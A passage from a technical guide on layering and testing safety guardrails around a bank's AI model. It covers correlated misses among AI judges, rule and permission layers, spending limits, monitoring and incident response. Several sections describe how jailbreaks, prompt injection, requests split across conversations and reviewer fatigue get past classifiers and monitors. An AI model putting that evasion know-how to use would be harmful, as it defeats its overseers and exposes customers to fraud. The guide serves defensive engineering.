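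| 5 | The stack in the background on ordinary traffic | Requests it would have refused, by layer | The traffic is unlike what the bank expects after launch |

Saving every score in test 2 lets the bank try new thresholds without running the model again. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* did this with one saved answer for each of 970 prompts. This method works for classifiers that only allow or block. Changing the system prompt changes the answers, so the bank would have to generate them again.

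The results of test 3 should nearly match what test 2 predicts. If they don't, the layers may be interacting, or the software connecting them may have a fault. Cunningham and colleagues found that such faults can act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers work. But a few differences are normal. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran the same 700 prompts with random choices switched off, 6.3% of the responses changed because the way the computer grouped the prompts slightly altered its arithmetic.

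Recording which layer stopped each request can show that a guard contributes little. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put the text guard WildGuard in front of two open-weight models that accept images, and counted its blocks separately from the models' own refusals. The guard produced 41% to 45% of all refusals when it read the attacks as sent, and 0% when the harmful request was in an image, which it could not read. Its share was 99% when the researchers gave it the plain request behind each disguised attack, but no real deployer would have that text. The bank should therefore test each layer on exactly the input it will receive in use, including photographs of letters if customers can upload them.

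In test 4, an attack should count as successful only if it gets past all the filters and produces the harmful output the attacker wanted, as *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) recommends. A text that gets past the classifier but leads to a harmless answer is worth recording, but it is not a failure of the stack. The bank's fraud staff can judge the answers and act as one adversary, and an automated tool can be another. Each adversary should have the same amount of time to attack the undefended model as to attack the stack.

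Tests need at least three repeats. With two repeats on Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a control φ of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third repeat lowered the average to 0.304, with individual estimates from 0.17 to 0.50, so the control was too unstable for any comparison.

If no attack succeeds, the bank should report how hard its testers tried instead of claiming a miss rate of zero. The full stack around Llama-2 stopped all 300 attempts, but these were three attempts at each of 100 aims, so they provide less evidence than 300 unrelated attempts would. Another kind of adversary might have succeeded.

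A very strong layer can also hide problems in the rest of the stack, as the guard classifier did with Vicuna. In that case, the bank should repeat test 4 without that layer. The result will show how much protection remains if the layer fails or an attacker bypasses it, though it won't describe the stack in normal use.

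## Choosing a second layer that fails on different cases

Once testing shows which harmful requests get past the whole stack, the bank can look for a layer that would catch them. So far the candidates have mostly been guards and probes, which rely on a language model to recognise harm. Yang, whose measure of how many layers a stack is worth appeared earlier, compared language models with a much simpler safeguard, a list of fixed rules.

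### Fixed rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang collected verdicts from five layers on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud setting. The correct verdict was to block 560 of them. One layer consisted of 174 rules, each a text pattern that software looks for in the proposed action. The other four layers were judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and give a verdict. Three were Claude models from Anthropic and one was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nobody reworded the actions to get past the layers.

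The table compares two pairs on the 560 dangerous actions.

| Pair | Missed separately | Expected to miss together | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The rules and the judge missed about as many of the same actions as expected if their misses were independent, while the two judges missed almost five times as many as expected. A deployer who already had Claude Opus and compared only the separate miss rates would have added Haiku instead of the rules, and let through 22 more dangerous actions.

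Yang also used a stricter count, which treats an action as missed if a layer escalates it to a person. By that count, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together missed 19 actions, while the rules with any single judge missed 7 to 14.

Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. But the new rules caught none of the actions that got past any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the same cases. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, did catch a few of the actions that got past the judges.

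Using judges from different companies helped little. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model was worth slightly more than two Claude models, but Yang had no record of the exact version or settings behind the GPT-5.5 results. Pairing a DeepSeek judge, which had complete records, with judges from the other two companies gave the equivalent of only 1.3 layers.

### Where the rules did badly

The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three collections that Yang combined, and 53% in the third. The third covered subjects that the default rules weren't written for, such as cloud identity and databases. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the other collections and patched gaps revealed by the second. A bank should therefore expect its own rules to do worse on new kinds of fraud than on the cases that inspired them. A layer that misses 53% of dangerous actions lets through about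 half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

Yang's test found no association between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but this does not establish that they fail independently. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative association to a strong positive one. Before calculating this test's results, Yang set a limit on how much association would still count as independence, and no pair met it after a correction for testing several pairs.

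A further test used 558 pieces of risky code collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and when rules were paired with a judge, the overlap in their misses was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. These pairs still did better than pairs of judges, but by less than in the main test.

The results also cover only a fixed set of actions. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then try to persuade the judge. The bank should keep the details of its rules private but assume that fraudsters may work them out.

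### Counting cases that a layer sends to a person

A layer that is unsure can refer an action to a person. This catches a dangerous action only if the person then blocks it, and Yang's study did not include that step. GPT-5.5 allowed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and referred another 47 for review, so its miss rate would be 1.4% if reviewers blocked all 47 and 9.8% if they blocked none.

Counting referrals as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most cases. For example, GPT-5.5 looked by far the most accurate judge when referrals counted as catches, but ordinary when they did not. Counting them also changes the comparison between four judges and the rules with one judge, because the four judges together then miss only 5 actions, fewer than the rules with any single Claude model.

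A deployer can replace both extremes with a measurement. Let a be the share of dangerous actions that the layer allows outright, r the share that it refers to a person, and h the share of those referrals that the person approves. Then:

miss rate = a + r × h

If reviewers approved 20% of the dangerous actions GPT-5.5 sent them, its miss rate would be 1.4% + 8.4% × 0.2, or about 3.1%. The bank can estimate h by mixing known fraud attempts into the cases its staff review. Until then, it should report results for both h = 0 and h = 1.

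The bank also has to decide what the software does if nobody reviews a case in time. If it lets the action through, h is 1 for that case. If it blocks the action, any harmless request is falsely refused. When two layers refer the same case, one person usually makes one decision, so the bank should not count the review as two separate chances to catch it.

### Recording which model gave each verdict

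Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but the service used Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field in each response naming the model. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection but 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. Without that field, Yang could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between types of action.

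Changing a judge model's version can greatly change how many dangerous actions it misses. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one run and 38 in another. The difference between the two Sonnet 4.6 runs shows that the way a deployer sends cases to a judge also matters. Despite these changes, pairs of judges still overlapped much more than pairs that included the rules.

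Self-hosting prevents a provider from swapping the bank's main model, but a provider can still swap a judge or guard that the bank rents. The bank should record the model name returned with every verdict, because the name it requested may be only a label. Yang's requests for "deepseek-chat" went to a model called deepseek-v4-flash. For models on its own servers, the bank can record a hash, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if the file does. It should also log the version of the system prompt, policy and threshold. If an update makes two layers start missing the same requests, these records will help staff find the change that caused it.

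### Why another language model may make the same mistakes

Yang estimated that shared difficulty, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how the study measured it. The rest might come from something the models have in common, but the study couldn't show that.

Larger studies of language models also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, those with the same developer or basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies.

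The same pattern appears in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. A bank that uses one model to check another's answers might therefore get a lenient reviewer even if the two models come from different companies.

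These tests asked about general knowledge and reasoning. Studies of models acting as judges are closer to the bank's situation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

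9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A unanimous verdict from several AI judges is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

More recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on that test and 0.60 on a test about safe answers.

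Mixing these models with small open-weight ones reduced the correlation. On the general test, it averaged only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so some of their disagreement came from making many extra mistakes. Adding them to a majority vote improved the result on the safety test, but on the general test the mixed vote would not have beaten the three leading models. In the bank's stack, a weak judge's extra mistakes could become false refusals.

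Using a different kind of judge may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two models that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, without writing out any reasoning. When one of them, Jev, was confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other model, the figure was 87%. The two models save money, since ordinary language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run, but they are less useful as a second opinion.

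### Different training data

The bank can train a guard on examples that other developers don't have, such as its own records of past fraud. Karne's retrained guard, described earlier, shows that new examples can greatly improve recall on requests the original guard missed. This approach mainly requires staff time to collect and label both harmful and harmless examples, and to repeat the work as fraud changes.

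Using a different base model is easier, but the benefit may be small. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) combined harm detectors built on Qwen and Llama models. The best combination raised the average F1 score from 86.7% to 87.7%, but running two models took roughly twice the compute of running one detector.

Training two guards on different data doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. Their base models may have learned from much of the same text, or the same AI model may have labeled both training sets. The bank's own records also omit any fraud that no one noticed. If the bank selects training examples from what its current classifier flagged, the new guard will learn little about what the old one misses.

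### Different inputs

Two layers can also differ in what they read. In tests on saved jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of an activation probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers.

The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the classifiers, and another classifier produced its training labels, so a labeling mistake could affect both layers. A probe takes little compute to run, but it fails on some of the same inputs as the protected model, as Karne's tests showed, and it needs retesting whenever the weights change.

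A check that uses account records could share fewer failures with the first layer, since a fraudster cannot change an account's history by rewording a message. For example, the bank could look at how long the customer has had the account and whether its phone number has just changed. This requires connecting the assistant's safeguards to other bank systems and handling more personal data. It would also be stricter with some honest customers whose account histories look suspicious. If a fraudster has taken over a long-standing account, both the conversation and the records may look normal.

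Extra information in a test can make a layer look better than it is. Yang found that a DeepSeek judge missed 7 of 87 dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection when it saw only the action, but none when it also saw a human-written description. Those descriptions often named the threat, which a real attacker wouldn't do.

### Fixed permissions

If an assistant can take actions, the bank can restrict which ones it can take. To use a tool, the model outputs a request with the tool's name and details such as an amount or account number. *Progent* (2025) describes software that checks each request against a list of rules and blocks any that no rule allows. The result depends on the request and the rules, not on how persuasive the conversation was.

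The rules Yang tested searched for dangerous patterns, so a new kind of dangerous action could get through. A list of permissions blocks any action that isn't on it, which is safer but also blocks legitimate actions that nobody thought to include. It is reasonable to expect such a list to fail independently of AI judges, but Yang did not test this kind of rule.

The main drawback of a permission list is that someone has to work out in advance what the assistant needs to do and update the list when its job changes. Permissions also don't stop harmful uses of an allowed action. If the assistant may send messages, a rule that checks only the tool and recipient won't detect a scam in the text.

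If a language model writes the rules, both layers can again fail for the same reason. *Progent* can let a model create and update its policy during a task, so text that misleads the model could also lead it to grant too much permission. Asking several models to write the same check would only partly solve the problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea of Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by twelve language models. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30%. Payment permissions are usually short, so the bank should have a person write or check them.

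### Spending and rate limits

A limit reduces the damage when every other layer has missed a fraud. It does not need to recognise harmful wording, and the software that enforces it can be simple. Suppose the bank decides to let its assistant make transfers. Each month, fraudsters take over 10 customers' accounts and persuade the assistant to send them the average balance of €4,000, for a total loss of €40,000. If the assistant can send only €250 per customer per day, and the bank notices each fraud after three days, the loss falls to:

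10 × 3 × €250 = €7,500

Customers who want to send more must use another part of the app, with its usual checks. The bank can reduce this inconvenience by applying the limit only to new recipients, but it must then protect the process for adding recipients.

The limit has to cover the total sent each day, because a rule that checks only each transfer's amount would allow a fraudster to send €250 forty times. The payment system should also calculate the total from its own records, because a total supplied by the assistant could be wrong for the same reason as the transfer.

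Fraudsters can still spread their activity across accounts. If they took over 100 accounts instead of 10, the loss would be €75,000. A limit on all customers' transfers combined would stop this, but an attacker could deliberately use it up and block honest customers' payments. Limits and permissions can also fail together, because both rely on the bank's login system to identify the customer.

### Human approval

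People may notice things that language models do not. Kohli estimates that groups of people provide roughly twice as many independent votes as the AI panels on the same kind of questions, though the estimate treats the people as interchangeable. But human approval is slow, and reviewers can miss danger even when they have plenty of time.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked software work done by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot, so the bank can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide whether an approval is reliable.

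Sending more cases to human reviewers can make the system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of cases. With that threshold set at 25 cases, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42% when the system sent only 64% of actions for review. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers get tired, and Turan did not measure how quickly real reviewers do. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one dangerous action among many harmless ones.

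The same misleading information can cause both the assistant and the reviewer to fail. If the assistant writes a summary of a transfer for the reviewer, a fraudster who has fooled the assistant may fool the reviewer through that summary. The approval screen should show the recipient, amount and account history directly from the bank's records. Asking the customer to confirm a transfer is cheaper than asking staff, but it won't help if a fraudster is using the customer's account or has persuaded the customer to make the payment.

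### What the bank should add

The bank's current assistant mainly produces text, so payment limits and permissions would not stop it from writing a fake message. In the earlier example with a φ of 0.4, 68 harmful requests a month got past both the model and the input classifier. The bank should test every candidate on requests like those and count how many more harmless requests each would stop. Suppose it gets these invented results:

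| Candidate | Miss rate on all 1,000 harmful requests | Caught of the 68 | Extra harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's general guard | 15% | 12 | 5,000 |
| Classifier trained on the bank's fraud records, reading the request and answer | 30% | 38 | 2,500 |
| Rule against answers that combine the bank's name with an outside link or phone number | 85% | 14 | 300 |

The general guard has the lowest miss rate, but it would be the worst addition because it catches the fewest of the harmful requests that the first layer misses. It also stops more than 400 harmless requests for each of those it catches, compared with about 66 for the fraud classifier and about 21 for the rule.

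The rule causes few enough false refusals that the bank can add it first. If the fraud classifier also catches 9 of the rule's 14 requests, the two together catch 43 and miss 25. The bank would then have to decide whether the 29 requests that only the classifier catches are worth up to 2,500 more false refusals a month. They may be if most of them are convincing fake messages from the bank. If most are too clumsy to fool anyone, the bank might use the classifier only to select conversations for later review.

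If the bank later allows the assistant to make transfers, it should set permissions and a daily limit before adding another AI judge. The assistant could start by moving money between a customer's own accounts and paying existing recipients. Staff could approve a small number of unusual payments, using details from the payment system. An AI judge might still help identify unusual payments, but the limit would restrict losses even when both the judge and the assistant are wrong.

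## Monitoring, incidents and repair after launch

Before launch, the bank can test only the attacks it has thought of. After launch, monitoring the logs can reveal patterns across a customer's conversations and harmful answers that every layer let through. The bank can also use the saved scores to justify changing a threshold, by checking how the new one would have affected last month's traffic.

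### Patterns across conversations

Someone with a harmful project can ask for its parts in separate conversations, each of which looks innocent. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this on nine hosted models with two harmful projects, one of them a phishing kit. The average success rate rose from 18.7% when one message asked for everything to 37.4% when each part had its own conversation, though the difference was small for two of the models.

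Three detectors were tested on 336 user histories. A detector that judged each conversation separately found 44.6% of the attacks. One that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history found 72.0%. Magnet, which keeps a running list of the harmful components that the model has supplied to each user, found 75.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across conversations rather than from the particular method used.

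False alarms would be a problem at the bank's scale. The published figures fit 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, with Magnet flagging 6 of the harmless ones, or 3.6%. At that rate, if 200,000 customers used the assistant, Magnet would flag about 7,000 innocent people. The real number might be lower, because some of the histories counted as harmless were failed attacks. Even so, the bank should use such a flag to choose which histories to read, not to suspend accounts automatically.

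Magnet also assumes that an attacker uses one account and that experts have listed the components of each attack in advance. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that split-up requests can still often evade a monitor that reads across conversations. A bank has an advantage because it checks its customers' identities, so a fraudster can't easily open ten accounts.

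### When monitoring misses the same cases

Monitoring may add little if it relies on the same flags as the blocking layers. At the threshold chosen earlier, the bank's input classifier flags 10,790 requests a month. If staff also read the rest of each conversation and record a reason, three minutes per flag is more realistic than two:

10,790 × 3 ÷ 60 ≈ 540 hours

That is full-time work for three or four people. They would find 800 harmful requests, all of which the classifier had already caught. In the example with a φ of 0.4, they would miss all 68 harmful requests a month that get past both the model and the classifier, because the classifier never flagged them.

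Reading some flags is still useful because it shows which harmless requests the classifier wrongly flags. But a random sample of 500 would be enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about 2 percentage points, and would take 25 hours to read. Staff could spend some of the time saved on other conversations by the same customers, since a fraudster whose first attempt set off the classifier may have then found a wording that did not.

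Running a different guard over the logs helps only if it can detect what the first one missed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Some of the agents had followed a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material such as an email. Monitors that looked for harmful content scored a hijacked transcript above a harmless one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Monitors that assessed the agent's actions did so 99% of the time. The guard models in the test had no category for prompt injection, so a bank that used one to block requests and another to review the logs could miss the same attacks twice.

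Pramod and colleagues also measured whether each monitor raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. No monitor did this well when an attacker had split the task into innocent-looking steps. With prompt injection, the window was usually only two messages long. If the bank lets its assistant make transfers, a nightly review will find the fraud only after the money has gone.

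### How many conversations to read

A random sample doesn't depend on any classifier, but harmful answers are so rare that a small sample will probably contain none. Suppose staff read 3,000 of the month's million requests, together with the answers, and find nothing harmful. This takes 150 hours. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

On a million requests a month, that limit is 1,000 harmful answers, which equals the total number of harmful requests, so the result would be compatible with a stack that stopped nothing. If 68 harmful requests a month get answers, a sample of this size will miss all of them about 82% of the time. To lower the limit to 100 a month, staff would have to spend 1,500 hours reading 30,000 requests and find no harmful answers.

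The bank should therefore not spread its reading evenly. Pinterest had a similar problem in measuring how often users saw content that broke its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the company's solution. Every item has some chance of selection, but items with a higher risk score have a better chance. The estimate corrects for this by weighting each violation:

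estimated total = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the violations found

A violation that had a 10% chance of being selected counts as 10 violations. The risk score affects only which items Pinterest examines, and a separate check determines whether they break the rules.

Suppose 20,000 of the bank's unflagged requests come from customers who had another request flagged or whose account appears in a fraud report, and that these requests led to 34 of the 68 harmful answers. Staff read 2,000 of these 20,000 requests and 1,000 of the other 969,210 unflagged ones.

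| Group | Requests read | Harmful answers expected in the sample | Each counts as | Upper limit if staff find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to another flag or a fraud report | 2,000 of 20,000 | 3.4 | 10 | 30 |
| All other unflagged requests | 1,000 of 969,210 | 0.04 | 969 | about 2,900 |

In the same 150 hours, staff find about 17 times as many harmful answers as in a simple random sample. But they learn very little about the second group, where the upper limit is worse than before. This kind of sampling helps staff find failures to study, but it is a poor way to prove that few exist. The bank should estimate its miss rates with test requests, and use monitoring to find kinds of fraud that the tests left out.

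In the example, the bank selects requests by account records because ranking them by its own classifier's score would make the requests that the classifier misjudged most badly the least likely to be selected.

A language model could do most of the reading. Dobi and colleagues report that AI labelling cost Pinterest less than a tenth as much as human review alone. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model would raise about 1,000 false alarms on a million requests and find at most 68 harmful answers, so most of its flags would be wrong, as with the classifier. Staff could check all the flags in about 53 hours, a tenth of the time needed for the classifier's.

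However, the labeller may miss the same requests as the model and the classifier, as AI judges often did in Yang's study, so staff should still read some randomly chosen requests themselves. They should also be careful with sudden jumps in the estimate, because one harmful answer in the second group would add 969 to the total. When Pinterest's figures move unexpectedly, its staff relabel the same items and send the ones that affect the figures most to experts before accepting the change.

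### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

To investigate a failure, the bank needs more than the texts, scores and settings it already logs. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written by an industry coalition, recommends also recording any documents the assistant looked up, the user's identity and a session number that links related events. A model may answer the same request differently next time, so the bank has to save the original answer.

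Customers paste account numbers, medical bills and other people's emails into a bank's assistant, so its logs would be valuable to a thief. Microsoft warns that privacy measures such as minimal logging and short retention leave investigators with less evidence, and advises companies to resolve this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

If full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping either a redacted copy or a hash with details such as the time, user and model. A hash can confirm that an exact text passed through the assistant, but staff can't use it to find reworded versions or to run the prompt through the classifiers again. The accompanying details can also put users' privacy at risk. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for NIST, the US standards agency,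 cites a warning that timestamps and records of activity could help outsiders identify users.

Keeping the text of flagged requests only would delete the evidence of every request the guardrails missed. The bank could instead keep all text in encrypted storage for a limited time, such as 90 days. After that, it would keep full text only for flagged requests, the random sample and open investigations, while scores and version numbers could stay longer. Past fraud reports can help the bank choose the period, because they show how long victims usually take to complain. The system should also record who opens a conversation and why.

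### Changes that call for a new test

Test results describe one version of the stack and one group of users. The following changes can make them out of date.

| Change | What may have changed | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model or release | Which requests the model refuses | Everything, including attacks that worked on the old model |
| Precision of the weights or cache | Which requests get through, even if the refusal rate stays the same | The model alone, then its overlap with each classifier |
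| Fine-tuning | Refusals, and the internal signals that a probe reads | Everything, including any probe |
| Guard version or threshold | Recall on the requests that the model answers | All layers on the same requests, and false refusals |
| Policy text or system prompt | Verdicts on requests that the edit was not meant to affect | All layers on the same requests, and false refusals |
| Language | Both refusals and the guards' verdicts | Harmful and harmless requests written by fluent speakers |
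| User group | The mix of requests, and so the joint miss rate | Thresholds on the new traffic, with blocking switched off at first |

A full round of attacks after every policy edit would be too expensive, so the bank can keep a fixed set of a few hundred harmful and harmless requests, run them automatically after each change, and investigate any result that differs. It should run the full round for new weights and major changes to the guards. It should also repeat the attacks every few months, even if it has changed nothing, because fraudsters change their methods. The version records described earlier will show whether a supplier has made a change without notice.

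### What the bank can repair at once

The bank can suspend an account, lower a threshold or add a blocking rule within minutes. It can also edit the written policy of a guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Retraining a classifier or probe takes longer.

Refusals are the slowest layer to repair, because the bank usually has to wait for the developer to release new weights, and those may have the same weakness. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The bank could instead fine-tune the model, but this could weaken refusals elsewhere and would require repeating almost every test. Until one of these repairs is ready, the outer layers have to stop the requests that the model should have refused.

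Microsoft divides its repairs into three stages. In the first hour, staff block known bad inputs or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they search for related cases and widen the protection. They then repair the classifier or model, which takes longer. Microsoft treats blocklists as temporary because attackers adapt. Such rules also cause false refusals, so the bank should give each emergency rule an expiry date.

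A single successful test doesn't prove that a repair works, so Microsoft also recommends a period of close monitoring afterwards. The length should depend on how often the failure occurred. If a type of request got through about three times a week before the repair, a week without one would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. If it got through once a month, the bank would need three months without one for the same confidence. Even then, the fraudsters may have stopped sending such requests, so the bank should also keep testing the repair with new wordings.

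### Self-hosted models without guardrails

Many self-hosted models are open to anyone on the internet. Researchers have studied this mainly through Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama has no built-in authentication. A standard installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but a changed setting or a common installation method can open it to the internet. Strangers can then send requests straight to the model, bypassing any classifier the owner has put in a separate app.

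SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days of scanning. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 152,137 addresses over a year of daily scans, but only 16,059 on the last day. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports a similar single-day figure, about 21,100. The totals are much larger than the single-day counts because most servers don't stay visible for long. In the year-long study, half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, though a tenth appeared on at least 90.

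These scans counted exposed servers, not cases of misuse, and could not detect every safeguard an owner might have installed. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts (about 0.1% of the total) whose system prompts explicitly removed the model's safety rules, so careless configuration is probably much more common than deliberate removal of guardrails. The consequences could go beyond harmful text, because 48% of the hosts supported tools that let a model act on other software.

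The hosts also ran similar models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were consistently the most common model families, and 72% of the compression formats that SentinelLABS observed used 4 bits. A jailbreak that works on one popular compressed copy could therefore work against copies run by thousands of owners at once, causing a common-cause failure across unconnected organisations.

Few owners install fixes after they are released. Xu and colleagues tracked, by address, servers running versions of Ollama that lacked fixes for five known security flaws. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% had been upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. These figures concern the server software, not the models' refusals, and people who expose a server by accident are probably less careful than an organization such as a bank. Still, the figures suggest that a developer who publishes safer weights should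 not expect most existing users to install them.

The bank can avoid this kind of exposure by letting only its guardrail software connect to the model. After every change to its servers, it should check from outside its network that nothing else can connect.

### When a harmful answer gets through

Suppose a victim shows the bank a convincing fake message, and the fraud team traces it to the assistant. Staff must first contain the problem. They can suspend the account, block close copies of the request and make the assistant hold each answer until the output check finishes. CoSAI advises copying the evidence before containment alters it, while Microsoft puts stopping the harm before investigating. The bank can do both if its emergency controls automatically save the current settings and recent logs. One named person should be able to switch off the assistant without waiting for a meeting.

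Next, staff reconstruct which layers saw the request and what each one did.

| What the log shows | Likely fault | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| No score from a classifier | It was down, or the software skipped it | The bank |
| A score for only part of the text | It never received the pasted email or attachment | The bank |
| A score above the threshold, but no block | The connecting software failed | The bank |
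| A score just below the threshold | The threshold was too high for this kind of request | The bank, at the cost of more false positives |
| A score far below the threshold | The classifier does not recognise this kind of harm | Its developer, or the bank through new rules or training |
| A harmful answer from the model | The refusals do not cover this request | The model's developer, or the bank through fine-tuning |

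If two layers missed the request, staff should look for a common cause by changing one thing at a time. They can run the original request 20 times, since the model's answers vary, and then try a blunter wording, another language and the previous version of each component. If both layers stop the blunt wording, the indirect phrasing probably explains both misses, as in Karne's experiments. If the previous versions of both layers stop the original request, a recent update is the likely cause. If a different change fixes each layer, they probably failed for separate reasons. Staff may not find a single cause, and they shouldn't delay the temporary repairs while they look. They should also search the logs for similar requests, because there may be victims besides the first to complain.

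The bank then has to report what it found to the model's developer and the guard's supplier, who can act on it. The developer needs the exact weights, compression and system prompt, the request and answer with personal details removed, and the model's result when run without the other layers. The supplier needs the same text, the guard's version, its score and the threshold. The bank should also tell each company that the other's product missed the same request. Otherwise, each could reasonably reply that one miss is within its normal error rate, and nobody would look for a common cause.

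The bank may find it hard to report problems with the model's behaviour. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe did not know where to report such problems, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and the review found that deployers and developers shared little information with each other. CoSAI makes the organisation that uses a model responsible for detecting incidents, so the bank should find out whom to contact before it launches the assistant.

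Customers need to know which messages were fake and what to do if they have already replied. The bank's lawyers should check the reporting deadlines under DORA and data protection law as soon as the incident begins, because the investigation may take longer than the deadlines allow. The bank should not publish the wording that got through, since other organisations run the same weights and can't quickly fix the model's refusals either.
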